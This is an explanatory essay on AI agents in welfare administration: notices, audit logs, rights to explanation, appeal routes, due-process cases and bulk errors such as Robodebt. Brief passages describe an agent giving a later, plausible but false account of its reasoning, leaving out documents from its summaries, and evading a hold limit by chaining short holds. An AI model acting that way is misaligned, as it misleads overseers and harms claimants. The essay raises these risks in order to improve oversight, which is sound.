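> We will not pay your income support of 450 euros on 1 May. The suspension covers May only. Section 14 of the Income Support Act allows us to suspend a payment if we cannot confirm your earnings. You told us that you earned 800 euros in March, but your employer told the tax authority that it paid you 1,600 euros that month. We wrote to you at 12 Mill Street on 8 April to ask for payslips and have not received a reply. An AI system compared the two figures, sent the letter and proposed the suspension. Anna Berg, a caseworker, read your file and approved the suspension on 24 April. Please tell us if the 1,600 euros includes pay for another month, or if we used the wrong address. We would not have suspended your payment if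 you had earned 800 euros in March. You can object by phone, online or by post until 31 May, and an official who has not worked on your case will review the decision. You can also ask for copies of the documents we used.

This notice lets the cleaner find both mistakes in a minute. She no longer lives on Mill Street, and half of the 1,600 euros was for February.

The first paragraph describes the action precisely enough for her to plan. The legal basis is more useful to an adviser, who can look up section 14 and check whether the office has met its conditions. The notice gives the sources of its facts because "our records" could mean tax data, a bank statement or a tip from a neighbour, and she needs to know whom to ask for a correction. If a risk score from another agency had prompted the check, the notice should mention that too.

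The cleaner needs to know which steps the agent took and whether a person made the decision, partly because her right to demand human intervention may depend on it. A sentence such as "we may use AI to process your claim" would not tell her either of these things.

The last paragraph gives the deadline and the way to challenge the decision. Committees of Australian lawyers asked for similar information in June 2026, when Australia's information commissioner was preparing guidance on automated decisions. According to the legal magazine LSJ, they wanted notices to explain in plain language whether a decision can be reviewed, what the time limits are and what to do next. They also wanted organisations to alert people in good time. For the cleaner, that means before 1 May, while the office can still prevent the harm.

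The office should be careful about letting the agent write the notice. An ordinary program can copy the amounts, dates and addresses from the records, so that a language model can't change them. It would also be sensible to text the cleaner, asking her to check her online account, in case the notice doesn't reach her. If the office had sent it to the Mill Street address again, she would have first learned of the suspension from her bank balance.

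### The record behind the notice

A notice has to be short enough to read, so it can't contain everything needed to check the decision. The official who reviews the cleaner's objection needs a much fuller record, and so would a court.

| What the office keeps | In the cleaner's case | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Her wage report and the tax figure, as they stood when the agent read them | Whether the data were correct and current |
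| Original documents and summaries | Her letters and payslips, next to the agent's summary of them | What the summary left out or changed |
| Tool calls and their results | The letter to Mill Street, with its text, address and time | What the agent did and whether it worked |
| Permissions in force | The limits on the agent's work in her file that day | Whether the agent stayed within them |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the tools and the office's rules | Whether a later update changed how the agent works |
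| Approvals | The caseworker's name, the exact action, the time and the documents she opened | What she agreed to and what she could have known |

The office has to store copies of the inputs. If the record contained only a link to the tax data, and the employer corrected its figures in May, a reviewer in June would see wages of 800 euros and no apparent reason for the suspension.

If the original documents are kept, a reviewer can find what the agent left out. The reviewer can compare the documents in the file with those the agent opened and discover, for example, a payslip it never read. An agent can also open a document and then ignore it, and the reviewer will notice this only by reading the original next to the summary. Thornhill could not tell from the news report on the US pilot whether the tax agency keeps the summaries, their inputs and the version of the tool.

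The office can easily forget to record which version it used, because suppliers update their products with little notice. With the right version, the office could rerun the cleaner's case with March wages of 800 euros and see whether the agent still proposed a suspension. It would have to do this several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The office can't run this test if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so its contract should specify how long old versions will remain available.

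The harness should write the log, and the agent should have no way to edit it. A log this detailed is also a risk to the cleaner, since it collects her wages, addresses and letters in one place. The office should restrict who can read the log, and should delete it once the time for any challenge has passed. The wait may last years if the office can still demand money back.

### Missing test records at the US tax agency

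A reviewer may also need records about the agent itself, such as how the office tested it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency, looked for such records and published its findings on 28 September 2026. It found documents describing numerous testing procedures for one of five AI uses and no testing documents for the other four, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

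Agency staff told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data and whether they suited each use. They had not made it a priority to write the checks down or standardise them. Five uses are too few to judge the whole agency, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. But suppose a taxpayer argued that the data were unreliable for people who had recently moved house. Without a written record of the tests, she couldn't find out whether the agency had looked into this, and the agency would have trouble showing that it had.

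The IRS accepted a recommendation to standardise and document its checks and told the inspectors that it had already done so. According to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses, and it promised to complete assessments for its high-impact systems by November 2026. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, had found in March that the agency's list of AI uses was incomplete (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

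### Logs, explanations and legal reasons

If an official asks the benefit agent in June why it proposed the suspension in April, the model cannot look up its earlier calculations. It writes a new answer from the file and the question, which can be plausible but wrong. For example, it might describe the cleaner as uncooperative when the log shows that the agent wrote to the wrong address. An explanation the model wrote in April is better evidence because it shows what the caseworker read, but it may still leave out what actually led to the proposal.

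The log is a more reliable record of what happened. It shows that the agent read the tax figure, sent a letter to Mill Street and requested a suspension two weeks later, but not why these facts justify a suspension under section 14.

Legal reasons must set out the facts the office accepted, the rule it applied and why the rule led to this result. Neither the log nor the model's account is enough on its own. When a caseworker makes the decision, the reasons must be her own. She can adopt the agent's draft if she has checked it and agrees with it, and a reviewer can then use the log to check the draft's facts.

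If a program decides alone by applying a fixed rule, the office can take the reasons for the decision from the rule and the logged facts. Giving reasons is harder if a language model has exercised discretion, because there may be no fixed rule to cite and the office can't prove that the model's explanation describes how it reached the result. An office shouldn't make an adverse decision this way unless it can give reasons that it can support.

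### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a misleading account of an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, although its assessment had led to the refusal.

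An Austrian court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice took a less technical approach, holding that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, because otherwise they can't effectively contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.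 Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the actual result and why this differed from what it had told CK.

The words "actually applied" matter for AI agents because an office would risk repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake if it sent the cleaner a model's later account of its decision without checking that account against the log.

The sentence about March earnings of 800 euros in the good notice is the kind of explanation the Court suggested. Such a sentence helps only if it changes the right fact. If she read only that the office would have paid her had she earned under 1,000 euros, she would know that the amount mattered but might not realise that the office had counted February's pay in March. So she also needs the tax figure and its month.

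CK could understand the explanation she received but could not check it, and most people will be in the same position. This is another reason to keep the full record, which a data protection authority or a court can compare with what the office told her.

The ruling applies to solely automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA case, these can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. If a caseworker really decides whether to suspend the payment, the cleaner may have no right to this kind of explanation. She can still ask for a copy of her data and check whether it is correct.

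### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act partly fills this gap. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision about her on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

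Unlike the GDPR's right, this one doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a suspension that a caseworker approved on the agent's advice. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a contribution from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right may have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR's and covers only high-risk systems. It could still be valuable for benefits, because caseworkers will probably approve many of the decisions agents propose.

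The start date of Article 86 is confusing. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave it as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the article's wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027.

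Article 86 appears to be formally in force, but it depends on the high-risk category, which doesn't apply yet. If the cleaner invoked it today, the office could reply that its agent isn't legally a high-risk system. She probably can't rely on the right before 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR and national law on giving reasons are safer grounds.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 should give people explanations they can use to challenge decisions. But people have to ask for an explanation under Article 86 or the GDPR's right of access, and they can hardly ask about a system they have never heard of.

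### What Australian agencies disclose

The public can sometimes find out about a system before it affects them. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) tested this by searching the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Four agencies disclosed automated decisions but were not clear about how they used them. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

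An agency with the authority to automate decisions doesn't necessarily use it, and the OAIC didn't ask the agencies whether they did. However, it found outside evidence of automation at some agencies that hadn't disclosed it. One regulator stated on its website that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, but a separate legal document showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both could be true, because a simple calculator isn't AI, but the website didn't mention the calculator. The OAIC therefore wants agencies to describe every type of automation they use, with a list of decisions and examples.

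The four agencies that disclosed automation did some things well. The tax office published a simple case study about a tax credit. Services Australia, which pays most benefits, has a web page on automation and mentions it in the privacy notices for particular services. The veterans' department lists the services that may use automation and the laws that allow it.

Australia will require more from 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must disclose whether a computer program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, and which types of personal information the program uses (Carroll 2026, *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*). The OAIC has also drafted guidelines saying that agencies should publish how they use generative AI to support their work (Law Council of Australia, *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*).

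These statements will help journalists, lawyers and researchers more than individual claimants. If a benefit office's agent counts a cleaner's February pay in March, she needs her own notice to find that out, because she can learn from a privacy policy only that the office uses an agent to compare wages.

### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

Agencies reasonably worry that revealing how they detect fraud would help people avoid detection. If the benefit office announced that its agent ignored wage differences below 200 euros, some claimants would hide amounts just below that. Someone who knew the agent's exact instructions could also write a letter that exploited them. Secrecy is already common at the US tax agency. GAO found that 65 of the tax agency's 126 active AI uses in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, though this figure doesn't show how many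 concerned fraud.

This is a good argument for not publishing how the office selects files to check, but a much weaker one for withholding the evidence from someone who is about to lose her income. The cleaner already knows what she earned. A claimant who did hide wages would learn that the office had found them in the tax data, and might ask to be paid in cash next time. The office should accept this risk, because otherwise honest people can't correct its mistakes.

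Australia's Freedom of Information Act contains a useful test for rules that affect everyone. As the OAIC explains, an unpublished rule must not harm a person who could lawfully have avoided the harm if they had known the rule. Suppose the benefit office had an internal rule against suspending anyone who ticks a box for late wages. Honest claimants who knew about the box could avoid a wrongful suspension, so the office should publish the rule. The 200-euro threshold is different because knowing it would mainly help people conceal wages.

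Independent experts can also check a rule that the public can't see. The royal commission into the Robodebt scheme recommended making business rules and algorithms available for such experts to scrutinise. An expert could examine the threshold and the agent's instructions under a duty of confidentiality, and report whether they treat people with irregular wages unfairly.

### Trade secrets

A supplier may object that an explanation would reveal how its product works. When Dun & Bradstreet argued this, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can't settle the question by itself. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this general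 exclusion, because each case needs its own assessment.

In the cleaner's case, the conflict is unlikely to arise, because the office can explain, without revealing any of the supplier's code, that its agent compared 800 euros with 1,600. A dispute over the agent's logs, instructions and test results is more likely, so the office should secure the right to keep these, and to show them to a reviewer or a court, before it signs the contract.

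Going to court is a slow way to get an explanation. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019 and the decision became final, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce it, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. The EU ruling on what she was entitled to know came more than five years after the Austrian one. The cleaner's rent is due on 3 May, so the first letter she receives has to include the explanation.

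## How one person can get an automated decision changed

Only someone with power over a decision can correct a mistake in it, however well the decision is explained. Suppose that instead of suspending the cleaner's payment, the office lets its agent propose a debt, which a caseworker approves. The agent has again counted all 1,600 euros in the tax data as pay for March. The invented law withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every extra euro, so the office sends her a notice for 400 euros, which it will recover by deducting 50 euros a month from her income support.

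She has five main ways to challenge this. The rules differ between countries, but a common arrangement looks like this:

| Route | Who decides | What they examine | Can they replace the decision? | Time | Cost to her | Do the deductions stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of data | The body that holds the data | Whether the figure is accurate | No, they can change only the data | One to three months | None | Not automatically |
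| Reconsideration | Another official in the same office | Facts, law and new evidence | Yes | Weeks or months | None | Depends on the law |
| Tribunal | Members independent of the office | Usually facts and law afresh | Usually | Months, sometimes over a year | None or a small fee | Depends on the law |
| Court | A judge | Mainly whether the decision was lawful | Often not; it goes back to the office | Months or years | Fees, lawyers and sometimes the other side's costs | Often only if the court orders it |
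| Ombudsman | An independent investigator | How the office behaved | No, they recommend | Months | None | Only if the office agrees |

### Correcting the data

The GDPR lets the cleaner ask the tax authority to correct inaccurate data about her. The authority normally has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. If it corrects the figure, it must usually tell the benefit office and anyone else who received the old one. She can also ask the authority to limit use of the figure while checking it, but this right has exceptions, so she can't count on it to stop the deductions.

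Her request would probably fail, because the tax figure is correct. Her employer did pay her 1,600 euros in March. The benefit office made the mistake when it treated all of that money as pay for March's work. A correction request works better if, for example, the tax authority has recorded a colleague's wages under her name. Even then, she would owe the debt until the benefit office cancelled it.

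### Asking the office again

On reconsideration, an official who hasn't worked on the case can read her payslips and cancel the debt the same afternoon. Reconsideration is usually the quickest route that can succeed, and many systems require it before an appeal. But the office is reviewing its own work. If its manual requires staff to count wages in the month an employer pays them, the second official will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

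Whether the deductions stop while a claimant waits can matter as much as the result. In Germany, an objection normally blocks a demand for repayment until the authority answers it, but it doesn't block a decision to end or cut basic income support, even though losing that monthly payment would usually hurt the claimant more than the debt.

### Going to a tribunal

A tribunal can usually look at the facts for itself. It could find that half the money was February's pay and cancel the debt without sending the case back to the office. In the lecture *Changing attitudes to independence of Australian tribunals*, Kyrou (2025) says colonial governments generally treated their first tribunals as part of the machinery of government. Attitudes to tribunals' independence changed only gradually.

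Some appeals don't need a hearing. Lawyers Weekly's *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings* reports that new legislation lets Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal decide more cases on paper if that is reasonable and the parties have had a chance to argue for a hearing. Two payslips could settle the cleaner's appeal on paper, but she would need to answer questions in person if the office suspected they were forged.

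### Courts and ombudsmen

Courts are more restricted. A US court reviewing a social security decision can change or reverse it, but must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. An English court that finds a decision unlawful will normally cancel it and tell the office to decide again, and the office may lawfully reach the same result. A lawyer could easily cost more than the cleaner stands to win in a dispute over a debt of 400 euros.

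An ombudsman is free to use and can investigate problems an appeal may not cover, such as a delay, a misleading letter or badly designed software. The New South Wales Ombudsman, for instance, reported to the state's parliament on automated decisions in general in *The New Machinery of Government*. But ombudsmen usually can't order a remedy. After Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the aged-care assessment system in October 2026, assessors still had to wait for the government to give them a way to change wrong results.

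Ng's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* recounts how Australia created its general tribunal, its modern law of judicial review and its federal ombudsman as a package in the 1970s. They do different jobs, so the cleaner would go to the tribunal to get her debt cancelled and to the ombudsman to complain that the agent kept writing to her old address.

### A hearing before the money stops

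Even a successful appeal can come too late. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, published in the Michigan Law Review in 1969, describes a woman in New York whose landlady wrongly reported that her husband visited every night. Officials stopped her welfare, and she waited four months for a hearing. Meanwhile, she and her four small children lost their apartment because she couldn't pay the rent. They moved in with her sister, who had nine children, and the woman's children became ill because she couldn't buy enough food.

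She joined the lawsuit that led to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Under New York City's procedure, a recipient had seven days to ask a senior official to review her case on paper. Recipients could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but officials conceded that they didn't meet these limits.

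The Court held that the constitutional right to due process requires a hearing before the state stops welfare payments, because otherwise an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The state must tell the recipient its reasons and let her present her case orally and question the witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, but the state doesn't have to provide one. The decision-maker must be impartial, have taken no part in the original decision, and give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

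The hearing can be much simpler than a trial. But the Court thought a written statement wasn't enough, because many recipients couldn't write effectively or adapt their argument to the official's concerns.

Justice Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, including deliberate fraudsters, and that many of them could never repay the money. The majority accepted that most of this money would be lost, but thought the state could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly. Requiring payments to continue also affects new applicants, because an office that can't easily stop a payment has a reason to take longer to start one.

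### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability insurance. George Eldridge had received payments since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, a state agency told him that it thought he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that it already had enough, and his payments stopped. The judgment, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), tells courts to weigh three factors:

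1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that those safeguards would need.

The Court decided that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped. Disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need, so he was less likely than a welfare recipient to have nothing else to live on. His case depended mainly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper, and he had been free to see the file and respond. The Court also expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it took place.

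The Court accepted that the wait could cause serious hardship. A hearing decision took 10 to 11 months, and Eldridge first had to ask for reconsideration, so he could have gone more than a year without payments. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that Eldridge's family had already lost its home to foreclosure.

The three factors resemble the terms of the approval formula. The first, the private interest, corresponds to *h*, the harm of a wrong action. The second covers *p*, the error rate, and *d*, the share of errors that the safeguard would catch. The third includes *c*, the safeguard's cost. But the Court didn't treat the test as arithmetic, and said that such cases involve more than weighing administrative costs against one group's interests.

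### The Mathews test for an AI agent

Suppose a US welfare office used the same agent and wanted to suspend the cleaner's income support because of the mismatch in her wages. Her private interest would be about as strong as it can be, because the benefit is for people who need it to live. That interest alone would put her much closer to the families in *Goldberg* than to Eldridge.

The Court judges the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An office could therefore point to its agent's low average error rate, even if the agent often misreads irregular wages. The cleaner's lawyer should ask the court to consider a narrower procedure, such as suspensions based on a single month's wages. She could also show that a ten-minute phone call would catch many of these errors, because her client would immediately mention the late pay.

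The agent affects the government's interest in two ways. It can propose suspensions far faster than officials can hold hearings, which may raise the total cost of hearings. But if the agent has saved caseworkers thousands of hours, the office can hardly argue that it has no time to talk to the people whose income it wants to stop.

A court would probably require the office to hear the cleaner before suspending her payment. For a benefit like Eldridge's, the office could usually rely on an exchange of letters, but only if the claimant receives its letter and an official considers the reply. The Court trusted the written procedure in 1976 because Eldridge could answer the agency's reasons directly. If an AI agent reduces a claimant's three-page answer to "claimant disagrees", the claimant loses much of that safeguard.

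### The White House rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies also have instructions specific to AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration but kept the idea of minimum safeguards. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics.

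M-25-21 calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on, for example, a person's rights or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide whether someone can keep a benefit, to detect benefit fraud or to impose penalties, so a federal AI agent that proposed suspending the cleaner's payment would probably qualify.

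For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, they must have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. They must also seek public feedback where appropriate, and give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies can use an existing appeal process.

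This gives people less protection than *Goldberg*, because OMB doesn't define "timely" or require payments to continue during the review. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If an agent marked the cleaner as uncooperative and an older rule-based program then stopped her payment, the memo could apply to the agent but not to that program. The memo also isn't addressed to state welfare offices.

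Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had the safeguards in place, and had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about their progress for *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. The Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that had met the requirements. Others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

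Some agencies reduced the work required of them by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. FedScoop found that the Energy Department did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. The change may well be correct, since an office assistant often has no part in decisions about individuals. But it shows that agencies themselves decide whether a use is high-impact, and therefore whether the safeguards apply. For uses that are presumed to be high-impact, an official must at least explain in writing why a system doesn't qualify, and the agency must publish a summary.

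An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year and report new ones to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Limited pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt out when possible. This exemption makes sense for a test on old files. It is harder to defend if a pilot can stop someone's payment, because that person needs an appeal as much as they would if the system were in full use.

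M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) treats it as the current guidance and describes it as more flexible than its predecessor, leaving more to the agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually, though they may report many ordinary commercial products together. A claimant's lawyer could check that list to see whether an agency regards its benefit system as high-impact.

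### When there is no decision to appeal

Suppose the agent marks the cleaner's payment as "awaiting verification" and renews the mark every week, instead of suspending the payment or demanding that she repay a debt. She gets no money, but she also has no letter, no date to count a deadline from and nothing the office admits is a decision.

Most appeals can be brought only against a decision. The US law in Eldridge's case allowed a lawsuit only after a "final decision", and the Supreme Court let him skip most of the appeal process but still required a decision of some kind. In Australia, the Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre, has called for clarification of what counts as a reviewable decision when agencies use automation.

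Some laws let people go to court when an agency fails to act. In Germany, a claimant can generally sue if a benefit authority, without good reason, hasn't decided an application within six months or an objection within three. US courts can order a federal agency to act if it has unreasonably delayed. But six months is far too long for someone who needs the money for rent, and an ombudsman may be quicker.

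The office can prevent much of this in its software. If a payment is more than three days late because of a check, the program could treat the hold as a suspension. A caseworker would then have to approve it, and the cleaner would receive a notice that she could appeal. The program should count the total length of all holds on a payment. Otherwise, the agent could avoid the three-day limit by placing several shorter holds in a row.

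### When the reviewer uses the same system

Suppose the official who reconsiders the debt asks the agent to summarise the file. The summary again describes the 1,600 euros as March wages. The official relies on this summary and confirms the debt, which is then recorded as checked by two people.

In an invented example, a caseworker and a reviewer each miss 40% of wrong debts. If their mistakes are independent, only 16% of wrong debts get past both. But if both rely on the same misleading summary and miss the same cases, 40% still get through. A reviewer should therefore start with the claimant's letter and the original documents rather than the summary.

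*Goldberg* bars an official from reviewing a decision he took part in. The reason for the rule also applies fairly well to an AI agent that prepared the original case. At the very least, the office should give the reviewer a file without the agent's earlier summary and recommendation.

Governments may also use AI at the appeal stage. Nevada planned to use generative AI to analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a result to the official in charge. Ng (2025), in *Combatting the Code book forum*, discusses the promise that this would cut the time for a decision from three hours to five minutes. An official could read a draft in that time but could hardly check it against a transcript, so a fluent draft could make the decision look better considered than it was. Ng is responding to Pasquale (2025), who worries in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* about reasons that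 no human has worked out.

In British law, the rights to human intervention that took effect in February 2026 don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) turns to an older rule, the *Tameside* duty, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. If the cleaner's payslips were in the file and the reviewer never opened them, she could argue that the reviewer had breached this duty. But she would have to go to court, and courts give officials some freedom to decide how much to investigate.

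### When each agency points to another

The cleaner calls the benefit office, which tells her the figure came from the tax authority. The tax authority says it only records what employers report, and her employer says it reported the payment correctly. All three statements are true, but the deductions continue.

Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026) summarises a theory of why responsibility is hard to assign. Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest argues that it is increasingly hard to maintain that officials always make the final decision, but that an algorithm can't hold public authority because it has no legal standing. She calls the result a hybrid.

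The body that takes the money should have to answer for the whole decision, including the facts it got from elsewhere. In the cleaner's case, the benefit office can ask the tax authority and the employer which month the wages were for, and they are far more likely to reply to the office than to her. If the office can't get an answer, it should stop the deductions until it can. A tribunal should also be able to decide the question from the payslips, without waiting for the tax authority to change its records.

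### How many people appeal and win

The same system can look bad or good depending on how its reversal rate is calculated. In *Mathews*, the parties cited rates ranging from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall. Both kinds of figure can be true. If an office stops 1,000 people's benefits, 56 of them appeal and 33 win, then about 59% of the appeals succeed, but the office has reversed only 3.3% of its decisions.

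Neither figure is the error rate. As in the Australian disability insurance and aged-care reviews, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 59% is likely too high. The 3.3% figure treats every decision that wasn't appealed as correct, including decisions about people who never understood the letter or were too ill to respond.

An appeal can also succeed because of new evidence. The Social Security Administration ordered fresh medical examinations in about 30% to 40% of appealed cases, so some of the original decisions may have been reasonable when officials made them. But an office shouldn't be too quick to excuse its decision this way, because its own mistake may be the reason the evidence is new. If the cleaner wins because she sends her payslips, they are new evidence only because the agent sent its request for them to the wrong address.

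To interpret its appeal figures, an office needs to know how many adverse actions it took, how many people challenged them, how many won and why. It also needs to recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

### Would quick decisions and cheap correction be better?

Supporters of automation can argue that a quick decision that is easy to correct is better than a slow, careful one. Governments find the speed attractive. The British judge Lord Sales noted in a lecture that Keir Starmer, as prime minister, had called AI the "defining opportunity of our generation" (Sales, 2025).

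The argument is strong for new applications. Suppose officials take 56 days to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 2% of eligible people, while an agent takes one day and wrongly refuses 4%. Half of those wrongly refused complain and get their money a week later, and the other half go without it for a year. On average, eligible applicants wait about 60 days for their money when officials decide and about eight when the agent does, even though the agent wrongly refuses twice as many of them.

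The result is different for suspensions, because the claimant is already receiving money and gains nothing from a faster decision. With the same error rates, the agent would increase the average time that eligible people wrongly spend without payments from about four days to about seven. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a year's income, which the averages do not show.

Getting a decision corrected also has to stay cheap and quick when many people seek corrections, which may be hard. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026), Janina Boughey, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, writes that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. She also thinks that many of AI's effects on other kinds of work seem overwhelmingly positive.

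Britain's appeal tribunals have record backlogs, and its public ombudsmen report similar trends. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) ask in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* whether AI is part of the cause, and note that more cases can also be a sign of better access to justice. The cleaner benefits if a chatbot helps her write her first appeal. But if the tribunal then takes a year to read it, an office that suspends first and corrects later will leave her without income for most of that year.

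## Repairing errors made in bulk and handling appeals filed in bulk

Suppose the benefit agent has wrongly suspended 5,000 people who, like the cleaner, received some of their wages late. If 6% of them appeal and four out of five win, 240 people get their money back and 4,760 don't. The agent also keeps making the mistake, because a ruling about one person's payslips doesn't change its instructions.

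Appeals can be rare in practice too. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported 2,699 appeals against Australian welfare debts of all kinds in the year to March 2017. The tribunal set aside the decision in 960 of them. One scheme in the same welfare system raised unlawful debts against roughly 433,000 people over about four years.

### Robodebt

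Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The government's software instead took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference received a debt.

Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives 500 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden 6,500 dollars while on benefits. The cleaner has a similar problem because the total is right but some of the money belongs to another period.

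The government collected the debts by cutting later benefits, seizing tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, puts the unlawful debts at 1.763 billion Australian dollars or more. The government recovered about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 people. Some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The markers on file that should have protected vulnerable people had often lapsed.

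Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, and public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against the practice. The department did not appeal, but it also did not apply his reasoning to other people. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a court's view that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following such rulings or challenging them.

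The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case. It later cancelled the debts and promised refunds, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* recounts. Two class action settlements added $112 million and up to $548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion. That matches the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to demand.

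### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS find claimants guilty of fraud with no official involved. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records, sometimes spreading a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. If the figures didn't match, it posted questions to the claimant's online account and treated silence after ten days as evidence of fraud. Many claimants had found work and no longer opened their accounts. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

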